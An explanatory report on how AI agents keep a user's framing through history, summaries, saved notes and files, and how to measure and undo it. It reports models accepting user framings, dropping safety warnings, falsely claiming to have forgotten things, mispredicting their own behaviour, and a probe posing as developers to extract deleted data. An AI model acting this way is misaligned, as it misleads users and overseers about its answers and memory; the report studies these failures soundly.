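# How long an AI agent keeps a framing absorbed from a user, and what undoes it

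## What does it mean for an agent to absorb a user's framing?

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by repeatedly calling a large language model and carrying out the actions specified in the model's output, such as reading a file or running a command. Someone who uses the same agent for weeks or months gives it a lot of text. Much of that text is facts and instructions, but it also reflects the user's framing, including what they count as a problem, whose interests they think matter, and which risks they consider worth mentioning. The agent has absorbed this framing when the framing shapes its answers to questions where the user hasn't asked for it.

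In a hypothetical case, the owner of a small software company has worked with one agent for six weeks. Before each release, her engineers run a security review, a rollback test (to confirm they can return to the old version if the new one fails) and a final sign-off. She finds these checks slow and calls them "red tape" nearly every time they come up. In the seventh week, she asks the agent to draft a release plan for a colleague who runs a different product and has expressed no view on the checks. The agent lists the security review under "possible delays", suggests the rollback test "if time allows", and gives no reason for doing either. The draft contains nothing false, but without those six weeks the same model might have presented the checks as protection against a failed release.

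### Framings, false claims and preferences

The standard definition of framing comes from research on news and politics. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more noticeable to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it or what to do about it. For example, calling checks "red tape" suggests that the problem is delay, that bureaucracy causes it, that the checks are pointless and that they should be cut. Entman also cited William Gamson's observation that a frame can gain great power once a single term encodes it, because people who use another term risk sounding odd or not being understood. An agent that merely picks up its user's vocabulary may take on the framing too.

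Frames work by omission as much as by emphasis. Entman illustrates this with Kahneman and Tversky's experiment on a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described a programme as saving 200 people, 72% of subjects chose it over a gamble; when they described the same programme as one under which 400 people die, 22% did. Both descriptions are accurate. This report uses "framing" to mean a way of describing a situation that determines which considerations count, without necessarily stating anything false. Entman also cautioned that the presence of a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences the reader, and this applies to models too. Whether an agent has absorbed a framing has to be judged from its answers, because even six weeks of "red tape" in its records do not prove absorption.

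A false claim, unlike a framing, has a correct answer. If the owner says that the security review has never found a fault, the review log shows whether that is true. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction. Earlier work on sycophancy (siding with the user's view where an accurate or independent answer would differ) had used checkable beliefs, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng and colleagues instead collected 3,027 requests for personal advice and looked at whether replies accepted the assumptions in them. One person wanted to become more fearless after some bad falls on a longboard and a near miss with a car. A reply that offers tips for fearlessness accepts the framing, while one that points out that the fear is sensible challenges it. Averaged over eight models, 90% of replies accepted the user's framing, compared with 60% of human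 replies. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. Each gave a single reply, so the figures measure how readily models accept a framing, not how long they keep it.

Accepting a framing is not a fault in itself. People accept most framings too, often for good reason. *FIGS* (2026), a later evaluation of sycophancy, applied the same framing scorer to replies from GPT-5.6-Luna and found that the scorer also flagged correct replies at a high rate once the style of delivery varied.

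Some remarks contain both a factual claim and a framing, and correcting the claim does not necessarily remove the framing. An owner might say, "The review is red tape, it never finds anything." The log can refute the claim that the review never finds anything, but not the judgement that it is red tape. If the log shows that the review found two faults in the past year, the owner may accept this and still think that two faults do not justify the delay. An agent that has the number right may also go on classing the review as a delay.

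A legitimate preference is something the user wants kept and may reasonably expect the agent to keep, such as short documents or British spelling. An instruction like "keep the risk section to one line" is harder to classify because its effect depends on who reads the document. In the owner's own plans it is a matter of taste, since she knows what the line leaves out, but in her colleague's plan it removes information he needs to make a decision.

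### How earlier talk reaches the model

A language model keeps nothing between calls. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and ordinary use does not change them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats models as stateless functions, meaning that every call starts from scratch. Developers who build on Anthropic's models normally send the whole conversation with each request, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*; a beta feature stores the conversation on the server, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request. OpenAI can store conversations for developers outside the model, but it still bills all the earlier turns as input with each request.

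A model's context is all the text it receives for one call, and the context window is the maximum length of that text. Earlier conversation can affect an answer only if it, or something derived from it, is in the context. Researchers can therefore experiment by changing the history the model receives. Anthropic notes that earlier assistant turns need not come from the model, so a researcher can write a history in which the owner complains about red tape for weeks, or delete the complaints and leave the rest unchanged.

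A session is one conversation or task run, with its own message history. A store is any place from which earlier text can reach the model again, and agents commonly have four.

| Store | Who writes it | When it enters the context | What the owner's framing might look like there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message history | The user, the model and the tools it calls | At every call in the session | Her remarks, and replies that repeat "red tape" |
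| Compaction summary | The model, when the context is nearly full | At every later call in the session, in place of older messages | "Goal: ship fast, cut red tape" |
| Saved notes | The agent, during a session or in the background | At the start of later sessions, or after a search | "User wants lean releases" |
| Working files | The agent or the user, in the course of a task | When the agent opens them | An old release plan that serves as a template |

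The message history can remain after a user closes the chat window. OpenAI saves individual responses for 30 days by default, and it exempts its conversation objects from that limit so that developers can continue them across sessions and devices. Whether a new session starts without the earlier messages depends on what the application sends.

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) traces how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, compacts a long session into a summary. Once the text passes a threshold, the agent sends the entire history to the model with a fixed request for a summary, which replaces the history in later calls. The full transcript may remain on disk, but the agent no longer works from it because summarising it afresh each time would be too slow and expensive. The paper gives figures of about $13 and 26 minutes per query for an 800,000-token session (a token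 is a word or part of one) with Claude Fable 5. Each later compaction therefore builds on the previous summary, so a phrase that enters the first summary can remain after the messages it came from have been dropped.

Saved notes carry text from one session to the next. OpenClaw stores these notes in plain text files, and its *Memory overview* states that "The model only remembers what gets saved to disk". One file holds the user's stable preferences and communication style, another holds lasting facts and decisions, and OpenClaw loads both when a session starts. The agent also keeps daily notes, and the two most recent days' notes load automatically after a reset. Just before compaction, OpenClaw runs a silent turn to remind the agent to save important context, and a background process later moves selected material from the daily notes into the long-term file. Commercial chat assistants appear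 to work more simply. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that they usually insert a fixed set of memories about the user into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context, whenever a conversation begins.

Working files are easy to overlook as a form of memory. *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists snapshots, patches and intermediate results among the things agents leave behind and often reread in later sessions. These files have no effect until the agent opens them and their text enters its context. Rule files, which hold a project's standing instructions, are different because the software loads them before work starts, though only if it recognises them. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same rules under two file names, one of which it ignores. On three of nine test tasks, the agent followed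 the rules in all four runs with the recognised name and in none with the ignored one.

Weight updates are a separate case because they change the model itself. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a scheme that separates memory in the weights from memory in plain text. If a developer trained a model on the owner's conversations, her framing could end up in the weights, and clearing all four stores would not remove it. Such training is not automatic. OpenAI, for example, does not train on data sent through its developer interface without explicit consent. Agents can adapt a great deal without weight updates, by accumulating and rereading text.

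### When a kept framing is a fault

An agent has good reasons to keep what it has picked up. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents* that lasting records save an agent from repeating work and let it fit a particular user or codebase. An agent that helps the owner shorten her release process should know that she finds the checks slow and what she means by "the red tape". Pulipaka and colleagues included 100 cases in which a good answer depends on memory, so that a model could not score well by ignoring memory.

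A workable rule is that a kept framing is at fault when it shapes answers meant for other people or answers to neutral questions. The colleague's release plan is an example of the first. The second happens when the owner asks what a rollback test does and the agent opens with how much time the test wastes.

Models have trouble with both. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) had models write formal messages to third parties, such as tax officials and loan officers, with the user's stored preferences in the context. GPT-5.2 applied 40.95% of the preferences it should have left out, and Gemini 3 Pro applied 86.48%. Telling the models to use only the preferences that fit lowered these rates to 21.52% and 12.80%. The preferences concerned style and tone (emojis, jokes, a nickname), which a user would probably spot before sending the letter, but a missing reason for a rollback test is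 much harder to spot.

Newer models still seem to have this problem. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) kept the stored preference and the request fixed but varied the circumstances, such as who would benefit, so that the preference suited one situation and not the other. Eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, used the preference in both situations in 71.0% to 92.0% of the pairs left after hedged answers were excluded. For example, one user drank only hand-poured coffee but had credit that covered only the self-serve urn, and Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and trying another shop.

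Pulipaka and colleagues reported a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models on neutral questions when the stored memories included the user's beliefs or attributes. They searched for combinations of memory and question that provoke failure, so this rate does not measure how often failure occurs in ordinary use. They also tested only chat assistants without tools.

Part of the behaviour may come from the instructions that accompany the memories. The prompts in *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) for Mem0, a memory system, direct the model to apply stored rules and preferences "unprompted, even if the current request doesn't cue them". If an agent with such an instruction carries "lean releases" into a colleague's plan, it is following the instruction.

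### Persistence and reversibility

Persistence is how long a framing keeps shaping the agent's answers when nobody acts against it, measured in messages, compactions or sessions. Reversibility is what it takes to undo the framing and how completely that works. For example, the owner might retract her remarks, edit the notes or wipe the memory, or someone might describe the checks in opposing terms.

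A framing can persist throughout a session and still be easy to reverse. If the owner's remarks exist only in the message history, they may influence several hundred messages and then disappear when a new session starts. Suppose instead that in week two the agent wrote "user wants lean releases" in its notes. For a month nobody asks about releases, and the note has no visible effect. Then the owner says in conversation that she was wrong about the checks. Her retraction enters that session's history, but unless the agent also changes the note, the next session begins with only the note. OpenClaw's guidance is to replace a preference in place when it changes, which is sensible, but the agent must first recognise that a remark about safety checks bears on a note that never mentions them. The same guidance has the agent write preferences as current directives without dates, so the agent can't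 tell from the note that it is five weeks old. Ding and colleagues warn of a related failure, in which an old summary overrides new evidence because the system retrieves it more strongly.

Most of the relevant experiments use false answers or accepted claims as stand-ins for framings. Researchers plant a wrong answer, or get a model to accept a claim, and check whether it returns. Other experiments track shifts in a model's stated beliefs over a conversation, or count how often agents save what users claim. False answers are easier to score because they can be checked against a known correct answer, whereas spotting a framing means judging what an answer leaves out. False claims and framings are kept in the same stores, so findings about whether a store brings old text back should apply to framings reasonably well. Findings about correction may not carry over as well, because a correction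 can replace a wrong answer with the right one, but when the owner takes back "red tape", that doesn't settle how much weight the rollback test should now get.

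## How can one tell whether a framing has gone?

Suppose the software owner takes back what she said about red tape, and the agent's next release plan still gives no reason for the rollback test. Her framing may have survived, or the same model might have left the reason out even for someone who had never complained about the checks. To tell which, a researcher has to put the same question to the model under three conditions.

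### Residue and residual ratio

For the clean measurement, the model answers without any exposure to the framing. For the during measurement, it answers while the framing is active, with the owner's remarks or a note about them in its context. The after measurement comes once she has dropped the remarks, someone has countered them, or someone has cleared the store that held them. Two numbers follow:

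residue = after − clean

residual ratio = (after − clean) / (during − clean)

The residue is how much of the shift remains, in the units of the measurement. The residual ratio is the residue divided by the full shift, so 0 means the answers are back at the clean baseline and 1 means none of the shift has gone. Repeating the "after" measurement over many sessions would give a decay curve.

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) used the same subtraction on multiple-choice questions. A simulated user insisted on a wrong answer, then asked the model to ignore that insistence. The residue was the extra probability the wrong answer kept, compared with the clean baseline. Shnaidman calls this hysteresis, though the strict sense of the word requires more. The baseline matters because a model finds some wrong answers plausible without any pressure. In the one-third of questions where the advocated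 answer was most plausible, it had an average probability of 0.298 before anyone argued for it.

The three measurements should come from separate copies of the conversation. If a researcher asks the question three times in one conversation, the agent's earlier answers are in its context, and it may repeat them.

The figures below are invented. A researcher has the agent draft the colleague's release plan 100 times under each condition and counts the plans that give no reason for the rollback test.

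| Invented case | Clean | During | After | Residue | Residual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift | 10% | 60% | 30% | 20 points | 20/50 = 0.40 |
| Large shift, three more plans without a reason | 10% | 60% | 33% | 23 points | 23/50 = 0.46 |
| Small shift | 10% | 14% | 12% | 2 points | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Small shift, three more plans without a reason | 10% | 14% | 15% | 5 points | 5/4 = 1.25 |
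| Small shift, three fewer plans without a reason | 10% | 14% | 9% | −1 point | −1/4 = −0.25 |

Three plans out of 100 hardly change the ratio when the shift is large, but when it is small they determine whether the framing seems to have grown stronger or reversed. Shnaidman left restoration ratios out of one comparison for this reason, calling them uninformative where the residue was small or negative.

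*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) scores how well models track a user's changing beliefs, not what the models absorb, but it offers two partial remedies. It adds a small constant to the denominator of one of its ratios, which prevents division by zero, though a ratio over a tiny shift is still mostly noise. It also counts a change in belief only if the change exceeds a fixed threshold, which would be more useful here. A study of framings could likewise set a minimum shift in advance and report only the residue when the shift falls short of it.

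The residual ratio also depends on how it is averaged. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) reports a mean residual ratio of 0.784 for one model, while dividing the mean residue by the mean shift gives 0.760. This gap is small, but it can be large if a few questions barely shifted during exposure. An average can also hide residue. For Llama-3.1-8B on one of Shnaidman's question sets, the mean residue was −0.058, so on average the model gave the wrong answer less probability than in a clean context, but the residue was positive on 55.6% of the questions. Reporting the spread across questions as well as the mean would show this.

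### The noise floor

A language model usually samples its output, so it can give different answers to the same text. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) calls this variation baseline behavioural drift and argues that researchers must measure it before attributing an effect to any intervention. The noise floor is the distance between independent clean runs, and a residue no larger than that is not evidence of a framing. In the invented example, two clean batches of 100 plans would often differ by four points by chance alone, so a residue of 20 points is well above the noise floor but a residue of two points is within it.

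Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated runs reduces prediction noise, and using the same questions in every condition reduces the effect of data noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that score around 50% must differ by about 11 points to be statistically distinguishable if each gets its own problems. With the same problems and results averaged over repeated runs, 2 to 4 points are enough. A study of residue compares one model with itself, so the differences between questions should cancel even better.

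Tallam's pilot experiment shows why a noise floor is needed. It gave two small models an edited self-description and 50 memory items, then restored the original description but kept the memory. It measured the distance between each response and a control response to the same task. The residual ratios, between 0.78 and 0.95, suggest strong persistence but may overstate it, because the pilot set the control's distance to zero by comparing each control response with itself. Two separate control responses would also have differed. Chance variation adds to distances in every run because distances are never negative, whereas it tends to average out in a rate.

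For GPT-4o-mini, the mean semantic distance was 0.196 with the edit and memory in place and 0.149 after the revert, a ratio of 0.76. If two independent control responses were, hypothetically, 0.12 apart, subtracting that from both distances would leave 0.076 and 0.029, and the ratio would fall to 0.38. The subtraction is crude, but it shows how much the result depends on the distance between control responses. The pilot didn't report that distance, though it could have been calculated by comparing the three control runs for each task. Tallam acknowledges that the ratios can't distinguish a residue from the effect of any change to the context.

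A small study may also miss a real residue, so failing to find one does not show that the framing has gone. To claim recovery, a study needs to set a tolerance beforehand and collect enough data to rule out a larger residue. Shnaidman's strict test allows a mean residue of at most 0.025 in either direction. It also requires accuracy, the probability of the correct answer, and the spread of probability over the options to stay close to their clean values. Without these additional requirements, a model that had moved from the advocated wrong answer to another wrong answer would count as recovered.

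### Controls

A residue above the noise floor may still have causes other than the user's view. The table lists the main controls, with Shnaidman's results and a version of each for the red-tape case. For comparison, the residue after a user had pushed for the wrong answer averaged 0.303 across seven open-weight models and two question sets.

| Control | Rival explanation it tests | Result with wrong answers | Version for "red tape" |
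|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral history of equal length | Any long conversation changes the answers | Residue of −0.007 | Six weeks of release work without an opinion on the checks |
| Mere mention of the view | It is enough that the words are in the context | Residue of 0.165 for a neutral mention, 0.072 for one marked as false, 0.046 for a quoted claim | A file noting that some teams call such checks red tape |
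| Advocacy of the correct or opposite view | Insistence disrupts the answers, whatever its content | Correct answer at 0.755, the usual wrong answer at 0.053 | An owner who keeps calling the checks a "safety net" |
| Reshuffled answer labels | The model repeats an old letter and not the answer behind it | Old letter chosen in 22.8% of cases, against 22.4% by chance | The same question in new words, with any list in a new order |

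A neutral history can affect a model's answers more than it did in this experiment. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) asked models for advice on conflicts in which the user had behaved badly. Before the question, they inserted unrelated, ready-made conversations matched in length to the real histories of 38 people. This filler alone raised the share of replies that found no fault with the user by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Llama figure is less certain because the model produced nonsense after 55% of the filler histories, which the researchers excluded. Where filler has such an effect, researchers need to compare the after measurement with both the neutral history and the clean baseline.

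A similar comparison in *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) reduced an apparent effect. Models had an unrelated chat in which the user mentioned being anxious and hopeless with numbers, then wrote their own notes. In later answers, four of five models left out important information more often than with neutral memory. But relative to the same chat without the remark, the increase was clear only for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

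The mention control is less conclusive. A neutral mention produced over half the residue of direct pressure, so exposure to the words accounts for much of the effect. The two conditions also differ in more than advocacy. The pressure history contained several rounds of insistence and the model's replies, while the mention came once and was followed by a scripted promise to answer from factual knowledge. Shnaidman accepts that the experiment can't separate the effect of the user's pressure from the model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier answers. A framing study could test this by deleting the agent's replies from the history and keeping the owner's remarks.

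The opposite framing is a good control, though not an exact equivalent of advocating the correct answer, since neither "red tape" nor "safety net" is the correct description. If both owners' agents drop the reason for the rollback test, the cause is probably something their histories share, such as their length or the hurried tone of release work. If the answers move in opposite directions, the content of the framing is the better explanation.

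The label test used only one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. On the question set in the table, the model chose the advocated answer 73.0% of the time before the answer letters were shuffled and 54.8% of the time afterward. It was clearly following the content, but the drop suggests that part of the effect came from the presentation. An agent might similarly give less weight to "checks" but treat "pre-release verification" normally, so a framing study should vary the wording of its questions.

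Testing agents that serve several people requires one more comparison. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) varies whether the profile in the context matches the user, to separate the effect of that user's identity from the effect of personal material in general. In the red-tape case, this would mean giving the agent another owner's history.

### What to measure

The outcome measure affects how much of a framing appears to remain and whether any is detected. Answer probabilities are the most sensitive measure. Shnaidman read the probability of each option letter, which removes sampling noise and detects shifts too small to change the chosen answer. This method needs access to the model's probabilities and a fixed set of options. Exploratory runs with open-ended answers gave weaker results that varied more by model, so the multiple-choice figures may overstate what a user would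 see in ordinary prose.

Asking the agent to make a forced choice, such as whether to run the rollback test, works with any model and gives answers that are easy to count, but it misses shifts too small to change the choice. It also suits framings badly because the question reminds the agent of the consideration the framing led it to overlook. An agent may answer "yes" every time and still leave the test out of the next plan it drafts.

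A judge model can score open-ended text, including tone and emphasis. In Tallam's first experiment, a judge rated how strongly responses showed a decisive, caveat-free style. The average was 2.0 for the control, 7.0 with the edited self-description and memory, and 5.4 after the revert, so the residual ratio is (5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68. That ratio rests on five tasks and assumes that a step from 2 to 3 on the judge's scale means as much as a step from 6 to 7. Judges also make mistakes. Jain and colleagues' judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of replies. Errors distort the residual ratio more when they are more common in some conditions than in others, for instance when a judge marks short answers as biased and the framing makes answers shorter.

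People can do the scoring instead. Jain and colleagues had participants rate, on a four-point scale, how closely a model's explanations of political topics matched their own views. Each participant saw one explanation written with their chat history and one without it, in random order. This comes closer to measuring framing than most tests do, because an explanation can take a user's perspective without endorsing any claim. Ratings rose by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points where the model could infer the participant's politics, but the history alone made no significant difference. The method takes each user's time, and a user who shares the framing may not notice what is missing.

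Text distance can be measured without a judge, but it reflects every kind of change. Edit distance, which counts the characters that have to change to turn one text into another, is particularly sensitive to length. In Tallam's pilot, GPT-4o-mini's responses averaged 1,580 characters in the control and 318 with the edit and memory, so the difference in length may account for much of the distance. Embedding distance compares numerical representations of meaning and depends less on length, but it still can't show whether a response moved towards the framing or changed in some other way.

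Tool choices show what the agent does, for example whether it runs the rollback test before a release. They matter most in practice, but each run yields only a few, and many things besides the framing affect them. An agent may run the test because a rule file requires it, and still describe the test to the colleague as a delay.

### Questions that bring out a framing

Fact-checking doesn't catch omissions, which makes framings harder to score than false claims. In Cahyono's example, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose memory held a planted preference for short answers without warnings, replied "Under an eave or awning." The reply contains nothing false, but it leaves out the warning about carbon monoxide.

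Some measures don't need a correct answer because they compare responses with each other. *SWAY* (2026) measures sycophancy this way, using differences in how firmly the user's wording commits to a view. Scoring a framing also requires knowing which considerations appear in the answer. Cahyono's benchmark tests this with 100 everyday decisions, each with a question that doesn't mention the risk and a list of two or three critical items that the answer should include. Only what the assistant remembers about the user changes between conditions. Two judge models, which don't see the condition, mark each item as present, vague or absent, and an item counts as dropped only if both mark it absent. The judges agreed on 82% of items, with a kappa of 0.63 after correcting for chance agreement.

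With neutral memory, 4% to 16% of answers missed a critical item, depending on the model. Adding one saved line about preferring short, simple answers raised this from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. That line is a style preference rather than a framing, and the main comparison measures answers without the line and with it, but not after removing it. The same scoring would work in a study that added that last measurement.

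For the red-tape case, such a study could use paired neutral questions. One question in each pair would be about releases, such as a request to draft a release plan for a colleague's product. The other would have the same form but be about something the owner never discussed, such as an office move. Neither would use her vocabulary or ask about risks. Before any runs, people who don't know her views would list what a competent answer should cover. For the release plan, this might include how a release can fail, how the team would restore the old version, who can stop the release and what harm a delay would cause.

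Judges would record whether each consideration appears and whether the answer treats the checks as protection or as a burden. If the agent leaves considerations out of release plans only, her framing is a likely cause. If it omits them from both plans, it has probably become terser in general. The drawbacks of delay belong on the list because a framing adds emphasis as well as removing it, and an agent that has absorbed "red tape" may mention delay in nearly every plan. The researcher should replace the phrase with a neutral term before scoring, since it would reveal the condition to the judges, and count its uses separately.

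### Why the agent's own word is not evidence

An agent's report that it has dropped a framing is weak evidence, although asking for one would take much less work. The report comes from the same model and context, and an agent asked to forget something can easily say that it has. In Shnaidman's mention control, the history contained an assurance, written by the researcher in the assistant's name, that the next answer would rest only on factual knowledge. A neutral mention of the wrong answer still left a residue of 0.165.

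Models are also poor at describing their own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pushback. Across nine evaluations, the predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with the measured rates. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but it was 0.28 when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give way to pushback in any subject, although its measured rate varied between subjects. Where a high rate was harmful, models predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for a generic agent. The study tested predictions rather than claims to have forgotten something, but a model would also need to know what is shaping its answers to make such a claim accurately, and the claim would make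 it look just as good as a low predicted rate does.

An admission can be misleading too. When Cahyono instructed models to keep critical information and to say if they had left details out, the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers with a gap the model didn't disclose fell from 54% to 5%, but the share with any gap fell only from 68% to 58%.

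## Does clearing memory remove the framing?

Suppose the software owner clears her agent's memory before lending it to the colleague. Her framing is sure to be gone if the agent now has the same weights and gets the same inputs as a fresh agent, which runs the same model but has never worked with her. A model's answers depend on its weights and the text it receives, so the two agents' answers would then have the same distribution. But clearing memory often leaves the weights or some of the inputs different.

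### The argument from identical inputs

For a single call, the model gives each possible answer a probability:

p(answer | context, weights, settings)

The settings control how the software samples the output. Six weeks of complaints about red tape can affect the answer only by changing one of these three things. If all three match the fresh agent's, every answer is exactly as likely as it would have been without her. In Shnaidman's experiment with wrong answers, the models recovered fully once the history was gone, which fits this argument.

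An agent makes many calls, and the result of each one enters the context of the next. If the cleared agent and the fresh agent start with the same context and can reach the same files, their first actions have the same distribution. The same action on the same files returns the same result, so their second contexts also have the same distribution, and so on to the end of the task. This argument doesn't hold if the cleared agent opens an old release plan that the fresh agent doesn't have. "Every input" therefore has to include whatever the agent can reach during the task, as well as its starting text.

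Clearing memory only returns the agent to the clean baseline. The owner can still bring the framing back in her next message.

A developer who can log contexts can check the second premise without repeated sampling, by comparing the text that the cleared agent and a fresh agent receive. People who use commercial assistants can't make this comparison. ChatGPT can list the sources behind a personalised response, but according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the list may not show every factor that shaped the response.

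### Are the weights the same?

The first premise can be false if the provider trains on the user's chats. OpenAI may use chats and memories from personal ChatGPT accounts to improve its models when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. By default, it doesn't train on content from business, enterprise, education or healthcare workspaces. Microsoft also lets Copilot users choose whether it trains on their conversations.

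Training of this kind changes a model that many people share. If the owner's remarks shifted the model, a fresh agent on the same version would have shifted equally, so comparing it with her agent would not reveal the effect. To detect it, a researcher would need a version trained without her chats. One person's complaints about release checks are a tiny part of any training set, so a noticeable effect seems unlikely.

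Weights adapted to one user are a more serious problem. A developer can train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on one person's data and load it with the shared model. A fresh agent wouldn't have that adapter. The survey *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) treats memory, prompts, adapters and skills as separate carriers of personal information and warns that cleaning the memory doesn't show that the others are clean. It recommends testing each one against a reference agent that never had the information. An agent that adapts only by rereading text has the same weights as a fresh agent, so any difference between them comes from their inputs.

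### Deleting records but not their summaries

Memory systems often derive summaries from the records they store, and deleting a record doesn't change existing summaries. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much deleted information could still be recovered. The researchers planted made-up tokens such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829 in users' chat histories, which a memory system stored as raw user turns, key facts or one-sentence summaries of each session. They deleted the tokens in various ways, then tried to recover them by asking for them directly, asking what the agent recalled about the user, and posing as developers who needed a debugging dump.

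The Forgetting Residue Score is the share of tokens that the agent still reproduces exactly after deletion. It is calculated separately for raw records and summaries, and the reported score is the higher of the two. No model could guess these tokens, so an agent that never saw them would score effectively zero.

With key facts stored, Gemma 3 12B reproduced 21% of the tokens both without any deletion and after the system deleted only the raw records. GPT-4o-mini reproduced 22% after the same deletion. Both models reproduced none when the system also removed the tokens from the summaries, whether by rewriting the summaries from cleaned text, purging the tokens or replacing them with a redaction marker.

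Most of the tokens had never made it into the summaries, so it would be wrong to conclude that deleting the raw records removed about 80% of them. Deletion had no measurable effect on the tokens that were in the summaries (a residual ratio of about 1). The deletion test used only 50 chat histories, and the 95% interval for the Gemma figure runs from 15% to 26%.

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested the argument more directly by comparing a cleared agent with one that had never received the information. In each of 200 invented cases, one copy of the agent received a private code, built a summary and then had the original message deleted. The other copy went through the same steps with a neutral message. When asked for the code after the deletion, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave it in 68% of these cases and in 64% of a second set of 200 built from unfamiliar templates.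 The unexposed copies never produced the code, and neither did agents whose memory had no summaries.

The summaries in this test were just the earlier records joined together, so the rates are better evidence that a deleted message can be recovered through summaries than of how often this would matter in practice. Recovery fell to zero when the system found every summary that drew on the deleted message and rebuilt each one from the remaining records. This required a complete record of which text came from which, and Saleh and colleagues describe this as an idealised case.

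Models could recover information even when its original wording was not in memory. In another experiment, the memory held the three parts of a code separately, along with a public rule for combining them. Three models reconstructed the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases, although searching the memory for that code would have found nothing.

An agent that has been only partly cleared can also refill its own memory. After Qwen had revealed a code, letting it save the answer raised recall in a later session from 64 of 76 cases to all 76. Mistral and Phi-3 showed little or no effect on the same kind of cases. A filter that blocked the new note did not remove the old copy. In the red-tape case, an agent might find the framing in an old release plan after a reset and save "user wants lean releases" again.

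### Asking the agent to forget

Many users will tell the agent to forget something. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives examples of this failing in commercial assistants. ChatGPT brought up a fact in the exchange right after the user asked it to forget that fact. Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories and replied that it would not retain it, but referred to it later in the same chat. In Gemini, the user deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, but other replies still revealed where the user lived.

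A request to forget usually adds a message to the history without removing any, so the next context contains the fact to be forgotten, the request and the agent's promise to comply. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), a benchmark of such requests, found that none of the mainstream memory systems it tested forgot reliably. According to the paper, some of them store the same information as raw turns, extracted facts and compressed notes, so deleting one copy leaves the others.

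Ohrimenko's proposed system, DeLLM, deletes a message together with everything the model wrote under its influence. A message m taints a later reply if the model wrote that reply with m, or another message tainted by m, in its context. The set Dep(m) contains m and all the replies it tainted. A deletion is correct if it removes every message in Dep(m) and keeps every other message.

Tainting can persist after the original message has left the context window. In one of Ohrimenko's examples, the model sees only the last five messages. The user says where they live in the first message, and the model's reply in the eighth still reflects it because the fourth message carried that information forward.

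In an ordinary chat, this rule would delete almost everything after the first complaint, because every reply has all the earlier messages in its context. DeLLM avoids this by building a new context for each question from at most five stored messages, chosen for their similarity to the question. It records which messages it used, and when a user asks for a deletion, it follows those records to find the replies that must also be deleted.

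Ohrimenko tested DeLLM on short personal facts and on invented author profiles. The table shows the percentage of questions about the deleted information that each system answered correctly before and after the deletion request. The model without memory is the clean baseline, and the residual ratios are calculated from these figures.

| Model and test | No memory | Ordinary memory | Residual ratio | DeLLM | Residual ratio |
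|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, personal facts | 1% | 100% → 96% | 0.96 | 100% → 2.5% | 0.02 |
| GPT-5-nano, personal facts | 1.7% | 100% → 98.5% | 0.98 | 100% → 2.5% | 0.01 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, author profiles | 32.5% | 75% → 70% | 0.88 | 95% → 27.5% | −0.08 |
| GPT-5-nano, author profiles | 35% | 89% → 95% | 1.11 | 92.5% → 37.5% | 0.04 |

With ordinary memory, requests to forget had very little effect. GPT-5-nano even became more accurate on the author profiles, possibly because each request repeated the information and moved it closer to the question. An owner who writes "forget that I called the checks red tape" may likewise give the agent a fresh copy of the phrase.

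DeLLM brought accuracy close to the clean baseline in every case, with almost no loss on the facts users wanted to keep. But its short contexts lowered accuracy on a separate set of questions about long conversations, from 84% with the full history to 79% for GPT-4.1-nano, and from 76% to 69% for GPT-5-nano.

DeLLM tracks how replies depend on earlier messages but doesn't link one user message to another. Ohrimenko gives the example of a user who says they live in Paris and, separately, that they usually run beside the Seine. If the owner complained about the checks thirty times, the deletion request would have to match each complaint separately.

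### Why a framing is harder to delete than a planted secret

Software can search for a planted token, and a scorer can tell whether it has gone, because the token has one exact form. The owner's framing can appear in different words each time. Her first complaint may contain the words "red tape", while the saved note has "user wants lean releases" and the old plan lists the security review under "possible delays". Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real requests concern information that people can paraphrase, and their exact matching can't detect paraphrases.

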